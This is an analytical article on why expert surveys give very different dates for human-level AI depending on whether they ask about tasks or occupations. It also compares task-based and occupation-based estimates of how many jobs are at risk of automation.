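For the task group, question order rules this out in two of the three rounds. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts labelled the HLMI block "1 of 7" and the single tasks "5 of 7". The 2016 survey ran in a similar order, according to Grace and colleagues, with the single tasks sixth of eight question groups. Respondents hadn't yet reached the laundry question when they answered the HLMI one, so it couldn't have influenced them, yet the gap appeared in both rounds.

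The 2023 round is less clear because AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions, and some people may have seen single tasks before HLMI. If they did, and if easy examples bring the HLMI date forward, the gap between HLMI and FAOL should have grown. The gap shrank in years and hardly changed as a ratio. The wait for FAOL was 3.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. This comparison is crude because ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds, but it shows no sign of a strong effect from seeing tasks first.

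In 2022 at least, the occupation examples came before the FAOL question, but their effect on the FAOL date is harder to determine. Estimates tend to drift toward whatever number a person has just considered, which psychologists call "anchoring". The low numbers for truck drivers and retail salespeople should have pulled FAOL earlier, while the high numbers for AI researcher and the last occupation should have pulled it later. The last occupation came immediately before FAOL.

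The four example occupations probably affect answers more by reminding respondents of particular jobs than through the numbers given for them. Two of the four are highly skilled jobs that take about a decade to learn, and one of those two is the respondents' own. A list of cashiers, cleaners, telemarketers and truck drivers might have led to earlier dates for FAOL, but AI Impacts used the same four occupations in every round, so its surveys can't show whether a different list would change the answers.

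### Physical work

Respondents may think of desk work when asked about tasks, and consider physical work such as plumbing only when asked about occupations. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts would then be the extra time they expect robotics to need.

The data count against this idea, although it is a sensible one. If robotics were the obstacle, manual jobs should have the latest dates. In 2016, every regional group gave AI researcher a later date than surgeon, by 34 to 83 years. Truck driver, which involves a great deal of physical work, had the earliest or nearly the earliest date of the four.

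The write-in answers show the same pattern. In 2023, respondents named occupations they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and Grace and colleagues sorted these into O*NET's categories. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Healthcare includes surgeons and nurses, and the arts category includes athletes and dancers, but construction and repair aren't in the top five.

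Respondents did not expect physical tasks to come especially late either. They expected machines to fold laundry within ten years. Wiring a new house was one of the later single tasks, but they still expected it before HLMI.

AI research is almost entirely mental work, so even a respondent who left all physical work out of HLMI would still have to include what AI researchers do. That respondent would have no reason to expect the job to be automated decades after HLMI.

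### Adoption

"Full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy. Grace and colleagues describe the question in their 2016 paper as one that "emphasized consequences for employment". Despite the instructions, people may have estimated when machines would actually replace the last human workers, and allowed time for laws to change and for unions and customers to accept automation.

The forecasts don't follow the pattern we would expect if slow adoption explained the late dates. Truck drivers work on public roads under heavy regulation, and retail salespeople deal with customers who may prefer a person, yet both jobs got early dates. AI researchers need no licence, and their employers are the companies keenest to use AI. Adoption would probably follow feasibility at least as quickly in this job as in any other, but it got the latest date of the four.

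Adoption may have influenced the date for surgeons, whom hospitals would presumably be slow to replace. But it can't be the main explanation, and the occupation group had one more reminder to ignore adoption than the task group did.

### The missing assumption about disruption

The FAOL group did not get the instruction about disruption, so they could allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research, any of which could make their forecast dates later.

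A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have to expect. Suppose that the two groups agree about everything else, and let *q* be the chance of a major disruption within *t* years. Even if FAOL never arrives in time after a disruption, it still arrives whenever HLMI would have arrived without one, so

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ (1 − *q*) × P(HLMI by *t*, given no disruption).

Adamczewski's tables list the average answers for the fixed-years format. For the next ten years, they are 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI, so *q* is at least 67%. For the next 20 years, they are 12.3% and 34.7%, so *q* is at least 65%.

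The respondents would therefore have to believe that science had only about a one-in-three chance of avoiding a major disruption in the next decade. Nothing else in the survey suggests that they were so pessimistic. When AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe, the mean answers were between 14% and 19%, depending on the wording, and the medians were 5% or 10%. Those questions left out other kinds of disaster, but two of the three set no time limit.

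The dates for individual jobs support the same conclusion. The question about truck drivers did not include an instruction to assume no disruption, and respondents still expected machines to be able to do that job fairly soon. The lack of that assumption probably makes the FAOL date a little later, perhaps by a few years.

### Unstable beliefs

Most respondents had probably never worked out a forecast before they took the survey. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive, and that the median respondent spent an estimated 16 minutes on the entire questionnaire.

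People who make up an answer on the spot are more easily swayed by wording, and the survey has other signs of this. The dates change a great deal depending on whether respondents are asked to name years or probabilities. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a later date for automating the job of AI researcher than for FAOL, which is inconsistent, because FAOL includes AI researchers. The difference was only about five years, though, and the curve fitting could have produced it.

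Instability alone doesn't explain the gap. If people were guessing at random, FAOL should sometimes have come out earlier than HLMI, but it came out much later in every round and in both answer formats. The two groups also differ by a factor of three about the next ten years, a period for which guessing is less excusable than it is for the far future.

Unstable beliefs more plausibly amplify the effect of a question's wording. Respondents with a settled forecast would give much the same date however AI Impacts phrased the question, but those without one have to rely on whatever the question brings to mind, and the occupation questions bring to mind difficult jobs.

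### Reluctance to picture machines in charge

The last possible explanation is motive. "Every task" is abstract, so a person can agree that machines will do it without picturing the result. "All occupations" includes chief executives, generals and presidents. A researcher who thinks of AI as a tool that people control may dislike the idea of machines doing those jobs and forecast a later date, possibly without noticing.

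On this account, people should have named jobs that carry authority as the last to be automated. Management came fourth among the write-in answers, with about half as many mentions as computing and mathematics. The same population gave a median 60% chance that machines would be vastly better at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, so they don't seem to have found that prospect unbearable.

The answers fit better with a more personal reluctance to predict the automation of one's own job. Of the four jobs, AI researchers gave their own the latest date, and when asked which occupation would be automated last, their most common answers fell in the category that includes it. They also skipped the question about AI researchers most often. In the format that asked for years, almost 10% of those who saw it left it blank, compared with an average of 4% across questions.

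The pattern may also have explanations other than pride. Researchers know in detail how hard their own work is, but know much less about what makes retail work difficult. They may also reason that machines able to do AI research would soon learn to do everything else, which would make AI research a likely candidate for the last job to be automated. Asking surgeons or truck drivers the same questions could help separate pride from inside knowledge. If each profession expected its own work to be automated last, pride would seem to explain much of the pattern.

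### What the public data could settle

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to the survey, and Adamczewski has published code for analysing them. Several of these explanations would take an afternoon or two to test, but nobody appears to have published any results.

The most obvious test is to compare the HLMI dates of people who saw different tasks. In 2023 each respondent saw four of the 39 single tasks, chosen at random. If the tasks came before the HLMI question and influenced the answers to it, people who saw hard ones, such as the open mathematical problem, should have given later HLMI dates than people who saw only easy ones. There should be enough data, because if AI Impacts drew the tasks evenly, nearly 500 of the 1,714 people who dated HLMI (about 28%) would have seen at least one of any three chosen tasks. The 2022 round would serve as a check, because its single tasks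 came after HLMI and so should show no such effect.

Other tests would use the occupation group alone:

- Sort people by whether they named a manual or a mental job as one of the last to go. If physical work explains the gap, the late FAOL dates should come mostly from people who named manual jobs.
- Count how many people gave FAOL the same date as their last occupation, and how many gave it an earlier one. Many earlier dates would be a sign of confusion.
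- Check whether people who see a high risk of extinction from AI also give later dates for FAOL, as they might if they were allowing for disruption.

Two comparisons would help test whether unstable beliefs explain the gap. AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI, and if the gap mostly reflects guesswork, it should be smaller among those who had thought about the timing a lot. The second comparison would use the question about all professions. If people who had just worked through the list of occupations gave lower probabilities than people who had come from the HLMI question, that would be good evidence that the list changes people's estimates.

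The existing data are least useful for separating the two best-supported explanations, because everyone who gave a date for FAOL first had to name a last occupation, and everyone who gave a date for HLMI had read the word "task" without a definition. To measure the effect of either, AI Impacts would have to vary it at random, for example by leaving out the request for a last occupation for half of those asked about FAOL.

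## What happens to forecasts when other surveys change the definition?

Both ESPAI definitions require AI to handle either every task or all occupations. Other surveys have set lower thresholds, and their median dates for some form of human-level AI mostly fall between 2030 and 2070, decades before the ESPAI's 2116 for all occupations. The lower thresholds explain part of this difference, but the surveys also took place in different years and reached very different people. In some cases, the choice of respondents seems to have mattered more than the wording.

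### Four surveys from 2012 to 2019

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines could do most occupations at least as well as a typical human. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) put the same definition to three new groups. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked instead about shares of all the tasks that people do for pay. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked AI researchers about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. It also asked participants from the 2016 ESPAI about AI Impacts' version of HLMI again.

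| Survey | Year | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most occupations | 2040 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI researchers | Most occupations | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 101 robotics researchers | Most occupations | 2065 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 548 readers of a news site | Most occupations | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 50% of paid tasks | 2028 |
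| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | The same people | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | The same people | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 289 AI researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 49 people from the 2016 ESPAI | Every task | 2076 |

### Half, 90% and 99% of tasks

The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is the clearest test of how the choice of threshold affects forecasts, because the same people gave dates for all three thresholds. A task counted only if machines could match a typical human at it. The paper distinguishes tasks from jobs, noting that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

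The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median respondent also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do half of all tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

Most of the wait is for the last few tasks. Going from 50% to 90% of tasks takes 15 years, or about 2.7 percentage points a year. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 25 years, at less than 0.4 points a year. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore doubles the wait, even though the unit is still tasks.

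Asking about one broadly capable system instead of a collection of narrow ones changed the forecasts less. The median forecast for 90% of tasks rose from 25 years to 32.5, and the forecast for 99% stayed at 50.

The threshold also affected how many respondents thought the milestone was possible. Fifteen predicted that AI would take more than 5,000 years to be able to do 99% of tasks, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpreted as "never". Only five gave such an answer for half of all tasks.

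The questionnaire may exaggerate these differences. Respondents saw the thresholds in rising order on successive pages, so someone who had just written "25 years" for 90% would feel some pressure to write a larger number for 99%.

The survey stopped at 99%, and "every task" could be a long way beyond that. The answers for 90% and 99% fit a simple rule, in which the share of tasks that machines still can't do falls tenfold every 25 years:

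share left after *t* years = 10^(−*t*/25).

This rule leaves 40% of tasks remaining after ten years, but the respondents expected 50%, so it fits the lower threshold only roughly. O*NET has about 19,000 task statements, so one remaining task would be about 0.005% of them. The rule reaches that point after 107 years, in 2125.

This toy calculation uses only two data points and depends on how finely O*NET divides up work, so it is not a usable forecast. But its result is close to the 2016 ESPAI date for all occupations (2136) and 64 years later than the date for every task (2061). If the hardest tasks do take this long, the ESPAI's occupation date is roughly right for a literal reading of "every task", and its task date is much too early.

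### Do people take "every task" literally?

There are some signs that a harder definition doesn't always produce a later forecast. In 2016, ESPAI respondents forecast that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Two years later, respondents to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave a later date, 2068, for an easier milestone, which required machines to do only 99% of tasks and didn't require them to be better or cheaper than human workers.

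The surveys' different answer formats make this more surprising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked all respondents to name years, which tends to produce earlier dates, while half of the ESPAI respondents gave probabilities for fixed years.

The 2019 survey supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 ESPAI date with their own method of averaging and got 2058 for machines doing every task. Their new respondents gave 2060 for more than 90% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe this as stability in researchers' beliefs, but the two groups were forecasting different milestones. The 2019 definition allowed machines to fail at almost a tenth of economically relevant tasks and didn't require them to be cheaper than people. If beliefs had been stable and the threshold had affected forecasts, the 2019 date should have been earlier.

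So either researchers paid little attention to the threshold, or they had become more pessimistic, by roughly enough to offset its effect. Answers from the 49 people the team contacted again give some support to the second explanation. They answered the same question about every task in both years, and their median date moved from 2062 to 2076.

The change was not statistically significant, and a sample of 49 is too small to be conclusive. The 16-year difference between this group and the new respondents also doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The group's forecast was already four years later than the full sample's in 2016, and relatively few of its members had studied in Asia, where researchers tend to give earlier dates.

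Different answer formats probably explain the gap between the 2018 and 2019 surveys. The 2018 respondents expected machines to do 90% of tasks by 2043, while the 2019 respondents said 2060 for nearly the same share. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues used both formats and found that people who named years gave waits 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities. Dividing the survey's 41-year wait in that proportion gives roughly 27 years for people who named years and 63 for people who gave probabilities. The first estimate is close to the 25-year wait in the 2018 survey, where everyone named years.

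A threshold may not affect people's answers much unless they see it next to another one. Respondents who saw 90% and 99% together put the dates 25 years apart. Many of those who saw only "every task" seem to have answered as though it meant "nearly every task". This would help explain why the ESPAI's task date is so early, but the evidence comes from comparing separate surveys, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

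### From most occupations to all of them

The share of occupations that machines must be able to do seems to affect forecasts even when each respondent is asked about only one share. Walsh's survey closed in February 2017, about seven months after the 2016 ESPAI. The AI researchers he surveyed expected machines to be able to do most occupations by 2061. The ESPAI respondents expected machines to be able to do all occupations by 2136, 75 years later.

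Both surveys drew on authors from leading AI conferences, though not the same conferences. They used the same unit and were conducted close together. The biggest change was the threshold, which can plausibly account for much of the difference in forecasts, because machines could do most occupations and still be unable to do surgery, AI research and hundreds of other jobs.

Other things changed too. Müller and Bostrom's definition also sets a lower standard of performance than FAOL and has no cost condition. Walsh also offered a fixed list of dates (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never") and interpolated between them. People choosing from that list might drift towards the middle more than they would if they filled in an empty box. Even so, these differences would need very large effects to account for most of a 75-year gap.

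Walsh's date for most occupations is the same as the 2016 ESPAI date for every task, even though "every task", read literally, is far more demanding than "most occupations". The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with people interpreting "every task" less strictly than its literal meaning.

Thinking about particular jobs doesn't inevitably lead to a date in the next century, either. Before Walsh's respondents were asked about human-level AI, they classified 70 occupations by whether they were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The first page included the five occupations that an earlier study had rated least likely to be automated. Even so, the survey didn't produce very late dates. Its definition required AI to do only most jobs, so respondents' forecasts didn't have to allow for the most difficult ones.

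### The same definition with different people

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040, and Walsh's AI researchers gave 2061 under the same definition. Walsh had expected a difference of this kind. Of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants had chosen to work on building it. Their response rate was 64%, against 31% overall, and they typically gave earlier dates than the others. Only 29 of the 170 came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI.

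AI advanced quickly in the roughly four years between the surveys, which, as Walsh points out, should have made later respondents more optimistic. The effect of the different samples may therefore be larger than the 21-year gap between the forecasts.

The readers of the news site, who found Walsh's survey through an article about an AI that beat professional poker players, gave 2039. This was 22 years earlier than the AI researchers' date, even though both groups considered the same 70 occupations and read the same definition. The readers also thought more of the occupations were at risk, with an average of 36.5 compared with the AI researchers' 31.1.

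Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar effect among experts. People they recruited at a joint conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people recruited at two more general conferences, and the difference was statistically significant for every threshold.

A gap of about 20 years between two surveys' forecasts is weak evidence about the effect of definitions unless the respondents were similar. The 75-year gap between forecasts for most occupations and forecasts for all occupations is harder to explain by differences between respondents, particularly since both groups were mainstream AI researchers.

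### A definition that mixes tasks and occupations

A more recent expert survey combines tasks and occupations in a single definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting geopolitical events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

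For LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is primarily non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The human standard stays fixed at 2025 performance.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Requiring machines to do 90% of the tasks in every occupation, as LEAP does, is stricter than requiring them to do 90% of all tasks. Suppose an economy has 100 office occupations, each made up of ten different tasks. If machines master all the tasks in 90 occupations and none in the other ten, they can do 90% of all tasks but fail LEAP's test. If they master nine of the ten tasks in every occupation, they can do just as many tasks, and they pass.

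LEAP's definition therefore requires an AI system to cover every occupation, but the system can leave out the hardest tenth of each one. It could qualify while people still chose which research questions to pursue, if this were a small enough part of a researcher's tasks. It would not qualify under FAOL until it could do the whole job.

A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition sets a higher human standard, has no cost limit and doesn't mention occupations, so a system could meet it while failing completely at a few jobs. According to the results section, the forecasts are for the definition with two conditions, so that definition is the better guide to what the dates mean.

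### What LEAP's 2050 means

In LEAP, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI and the median superforecaster gave 2047. These dates are not directly comparable with the ESPAI's because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Panelists had first given the probability of that happening, and the median was 80% for both groups. The milestone was a majority of panelists agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen some time after the system is built.

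A date that assumes arrival before 2100 can't be later than 2099, however pessimistic a person is. To remove the assumption, multiply the probabilities:

P(AGI by *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by *t*, given AGI before 2100).

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate because it relies on that straight line and combines the medians of separate answers, but it is fairer to compare with the ESPAI's medians of 2047 for every task and 2116 for all occupations.

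The probabilities for 2100 are easier to compare. LEAP's experts gave AGI an 80% chance by then, while the ESPAI respondents gave FAOL less than 50%. Even when a definition mentions every occupation, or at least every office occupation, the forecast can be much closer to the ESPAI's date for tasks than to the one for occupations.

LEAP's earlier date could come from its 10% allowance, which removes the tasks that should take longest, or from its cost limit, which is looser than FAOL's requirement that machines be cheaper than people. Excluding physical jobs seems less important, because ESPAI respondents did not generally expect those jobs to be automated last. But other LEAP conditions, such as the 90th-percentile standard and the requirement that panelists agree, should make its date later.

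LEAP surveyed a broader group than the ESPAI, two and a half years later. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both rounds modestly raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040. The average rise on a ten-point scale was 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, and 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Similar changes over two and a half years could still add up to a large shift.

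Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months by more than AI experts had, so their record elsewhere is not necessarily a reason to give superforecasters more weight here.

The same panel also forecast a much narrower milestone, which gives some idea of how much the choice of milestone affects forecasts when the forecasters stay the same. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. That is about 20 years before the median expert's date for AI doing nearly all the tasks of every office job, even assuming AGI arrives this century.

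### Every cognitive task by 2030

A survey by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got a far earlier date with an apparently stricter threshold. The group asked people to predict how AI would develop during 2025 and when HLMI would arrive, which it defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The median answer was 2030, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by Eli, who worked on the survey.

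The AI Futures definition requires AI to do "every cognitive task", so AI can't meet it while failing at a difficult tenth of each occupation. The definition is easier to meet in one respect because it has no cost limit, but LEAP's limit of five times the human cost is already generous. If definitions determined the dates, the AI Futures date should probably have been later than LEAP's. Instead, it was 20 years earlier than the experts' conditional date and 17 years earlier than the superforecasters'.

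Timing doesn't explain this either, since people made these forecasts before LEAP's eighth round, so the most likely reason is who responded. The leaderboard lists 413 forecasters, who chose to make detailed predictions about AI benchmarks and revenues. People who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to do that than people who don't.

The forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Eli writes that, "naively", the benchmark results suggest HLMI is about on track for 2030. The caveat is warranted because people who expected HLMI by 2030 or earlier did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later, so accuracy on those questions is no reason to prefer the earlier date.

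Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that differing definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement about AGI across the field, but that plenty remains when definitions and information are the same. They note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### How much of your own work by 2030?

A survey can also fix the year and ask how much of a job machines will be able to do by then. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI expectations gap*, a study for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They surveyed US adults and Anthropic staff in August 2026. The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff from every department, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

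On average, US workers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their working hours, while Anthropic staff expected 75%. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

The unit here is hours of work rather than tasks or whole occupations, so driving would count for most of a truck driver's job because it takes up most of the day. A threshold can also hide much of what respondents expect. Reporting that 5% of workers expect AI to do nearly all of their job by 2030 makes the public sound dismissive of AI, but the workers surveyed expect it to be capable of more than a quarter of their work within about four years.

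The two groups were describing different jobs, so the gap between 28% and 75% doesn't only reflect different beliefs about AI. A software engineer and a nurse could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers about their own hours.

Another survey question gave everyone the same target. When asked whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 39% of US adults and 91% of staff said yes. Respondents were judging technical ability, whether or not anyone would use it. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would progress. The staff see frontier AI every day, which may make them better informed, but they have also chosen to work for a company whose plans depend on rapid progress.

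Neither sample represents AI researchers in general. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the analysis excluded those who answered "don't know", between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When the polling firm put the questions to 7,613 US adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%.

Heavy AI users give higher estimates of how much work AI can do than US workers in general. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic (2026) launched in April, half said AI could already handle half of their work, The Decoder reports. That is a larger share than the average US worker expects AI to be able to handle in 2030.

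None of these answers gives a date for a whole occupation. An engineer could expect AI to be able to do 80% of her current work by 2030 but the rest only by 2080. A survey would have to ask separately when she expects AI to be able to do her whole job.

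## Does counting tasks or occupations change estimates of how many jobs are at risk?

Yes, in the best-known case the estimate based on occupations was about five times the one based on tasks. "The Future of Employment" (2013) judged occupations as wholes and put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. "The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) looked at the tasks individual workers do and put the figure at 9%. Judging whole occupations made automation look closer in these studies, whereas AI researchers in surveys give much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

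In these studies a job is one person's position, and an occupation is the category it belongs to. Two bookkeepers share an occupation but have separate jobs, and they may spend their days quite differently.

### Judging whole occupations

The 47% comes from *The Future of Employment* by Frey and Osborne (2013). Their method had five steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought existing technology could do all of its tasks, given enough data.
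2. They chose nine O*NET ratings for things that machines did badly at the time. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern other people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
3. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from the ratings. It gives each occupation a number *f* and converts that into a probability, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)).
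4. They ran the classifier on 702 occupations, including the original 70.
5. They classed every occupation with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and added up the people who worked in those occupations in 2010.

The high-risk group came to 47% of employment. Another 19% was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% was below 0.3.

The 0.7 is the probability that a whole occupation is automatable, not the share of its tasks that are. Similarly, 47% is not the model's estimate of the share of employment that will be automatable. If we take the probabilities at face value, that share could be anywhere from 39% (if every occupation is at the bottom of its band) to 70% (if every occupation is at the top).

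To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained it on half of the labels and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a pattern in the ratings, but they could still be wrong, because a classifier can learn consistent mistakes just as easily.

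The standard for a 1 was strict, similar to the FAOL definition except that machines didn't have to be cheaper than people. Even so, the researchers gave 37 of the 70 occupations a 1, according to Walsh, who later asked other experts about the same list.

### Looking at what each worker does

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks, and that many of those people do some tasks that machines can't. Their data came from an OECD survey in which adults report what they do at work.

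They reused the 2013 probabilities instead of making new judgements about which tasks machines could do. They matched these probabilities to the American workers in the survey, then estimated how the probabilities varied with workers' tasks and with characteristics such as education, income and firm size. This gave each worker a separate score. In the United States, 9% of workers scored at least 70%. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

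Bookkeeping clerks are an example of how much the methods can differ. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% probability of being automatable, but Arntz and colleagues point out that only 24% of these clerks do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact.

If 100 clerks all get their occupation's score, all 100 are at high risk. If each clerk instead gets a personal score, and the 24 who work alone score 80% while the other 76 score 60% (both scores are invented), only 24 are at high risk. The occupation then looks mostly safe, even though the average score is still about 65%. The contrast would be sharper for retail salespeople, whose occupation scored 92%, because only 4% of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

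Part of the fall from 47% to 9% may be a statistical artifact. A regression's predictions usually vary less than the scores it is fitted to, so fewer of them reach a high threshold such as 70%. Suppose half of all workers have an occupation score of 95% and the other half 5%, and the survey records only whether they attend meetings, which half of them do. If 65% of the workers who skip meetings come from the high-scoring half, and 35% of those who attend do, the regression predicts 63.5% for workers who skip meetings and 36.5% for those who attend. The share of workers at high risk drops from 50% to zero without any new information about what machines can do.

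Arntz and colleagues attribute the fall to differences between workers' tasks. They found that scores moved away from both extremes, but we would expect that shift under either explanation.

There is also a good argument for judging occupations as wholes: employers can redesign the work. Frey and Osborne describe how Kiva Systems, a robotics firm, helped warehouse robots navigate by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. They tried to allow for such simplification when they labelled occupations, but a list of today's tasks leaves it out. If software did all the bookkeeping, the clerks' meetings with one another would presumably stop too, so it is odd to count them as protecting the job from automation.

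Arntz and colleagues cite research showing that most of the adjustment to earlier computers came from changes in the tasks within occupations, not in how many people each occupation employed. This supports examining the tasks within each occupation, at least for a technology that can do only some of the work.

Both figures are now dated because they reflect what experts believed about machines in 2013, when Frey and Osborne thought highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated for decades.

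### Tasks that a language model could speed up

Studies of language models mostly measure exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. The standard scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality, so an exposed task may still need a person.

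Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted O*NET's tasks and activities into three classes:

- **E0:** a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- **E1:** a language model alone would at least halve the time.
- **E2:** a language model would at least halve the time, but only with additional software that someone could build on top of it.

An occupation's usual exposure score is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. On this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed. Both figures use the same task ratings, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the choice of threshold.

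The choice to give E2 half credit affects the estimate even more. If software that nobody had built gets no credit, 3% of workers have over half their tasks exposed, compared with 49% if it gets full credit. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, gives a similar range, from 1.8% of jobs to just over 46%.

The number of occupations classed as fully exposed also depends heavily on the rater. When E2 tasks received full credit, the human raters put 15 in that group and GPT-4 put 86.

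The same dataset includes a second scale, which is closer to automation. It estimates how much of each task AI could complete at high quality. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, combined these ratings with US employment figures for 2024:

| How much of the job AI could do | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|
| At least some | 71% |
| At least half | 42% |
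| At least 90% | More than 25% |
| All of it | About 1% |

More than a quarter of US jobs are between 90% and 99%, and almost none are at 100%. On these ratings, AI would already have reached human level in over a quarter of US jobs if the definition ignored the hardest tenth of each job, but in only about one in a hundred if it required the whole job.

Small differences in how analysts read the scale also change the estimates a lot. Arnon estimated that AI could affect 40% of US economic output, about twice what the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated from the same ratings. The estimates differ mainly because Acemoglu left out tasks where AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work.

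These ratings date from 2023, when publicly available language models were from the GPT-3.5 family. They are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026, but the choice of threshold affects the estimates whether or not the ratings are current.

### Weighting tasks by time

Counting an occupation's tasks doesn't measure how much working time they take. Driving, for instance, accounts for only a few of a truck driver's listed tasks but takes up most of the day. Eloundou and colleagues gave "core" tasks twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, but this weighting is only a weak guide to how long each task takes.

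Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimate the missing times. If *s*ᵢ is the share of working time spent on task *i*, and *x*ᵢ is 1 when the task is exposed and 0 when it isn't, then the exposed share of an occupation's time is

*s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*x*ₙ.

The time a worker spends on a task is how often they do it multiplied by how long it takes. O*NET surveys workers about frequency, but no public dataset covers duration. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to compare pairs of tasks in the same occupation and estimate which one takes longer. They then calculated durations that fit the resulting ranking and add up to a seven-hour day.

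For some occupations the results are very different from a count of tasks:

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | About 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but spend most of their time on massage. Many of actuaries' tasks involve explaining and negotiating, but they spend most of their time on analysis and calculation.

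Weighting by time lowers exposure for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed. It also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer-service occupations, and many of the replacements are analytical, such as economists and statisticians.

The individual figures are approximate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the rankings with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, and the estimates agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's own ranking did. But in 64% of occupations, no set of durations fit the whole ranking, so the team had to drop part of it.

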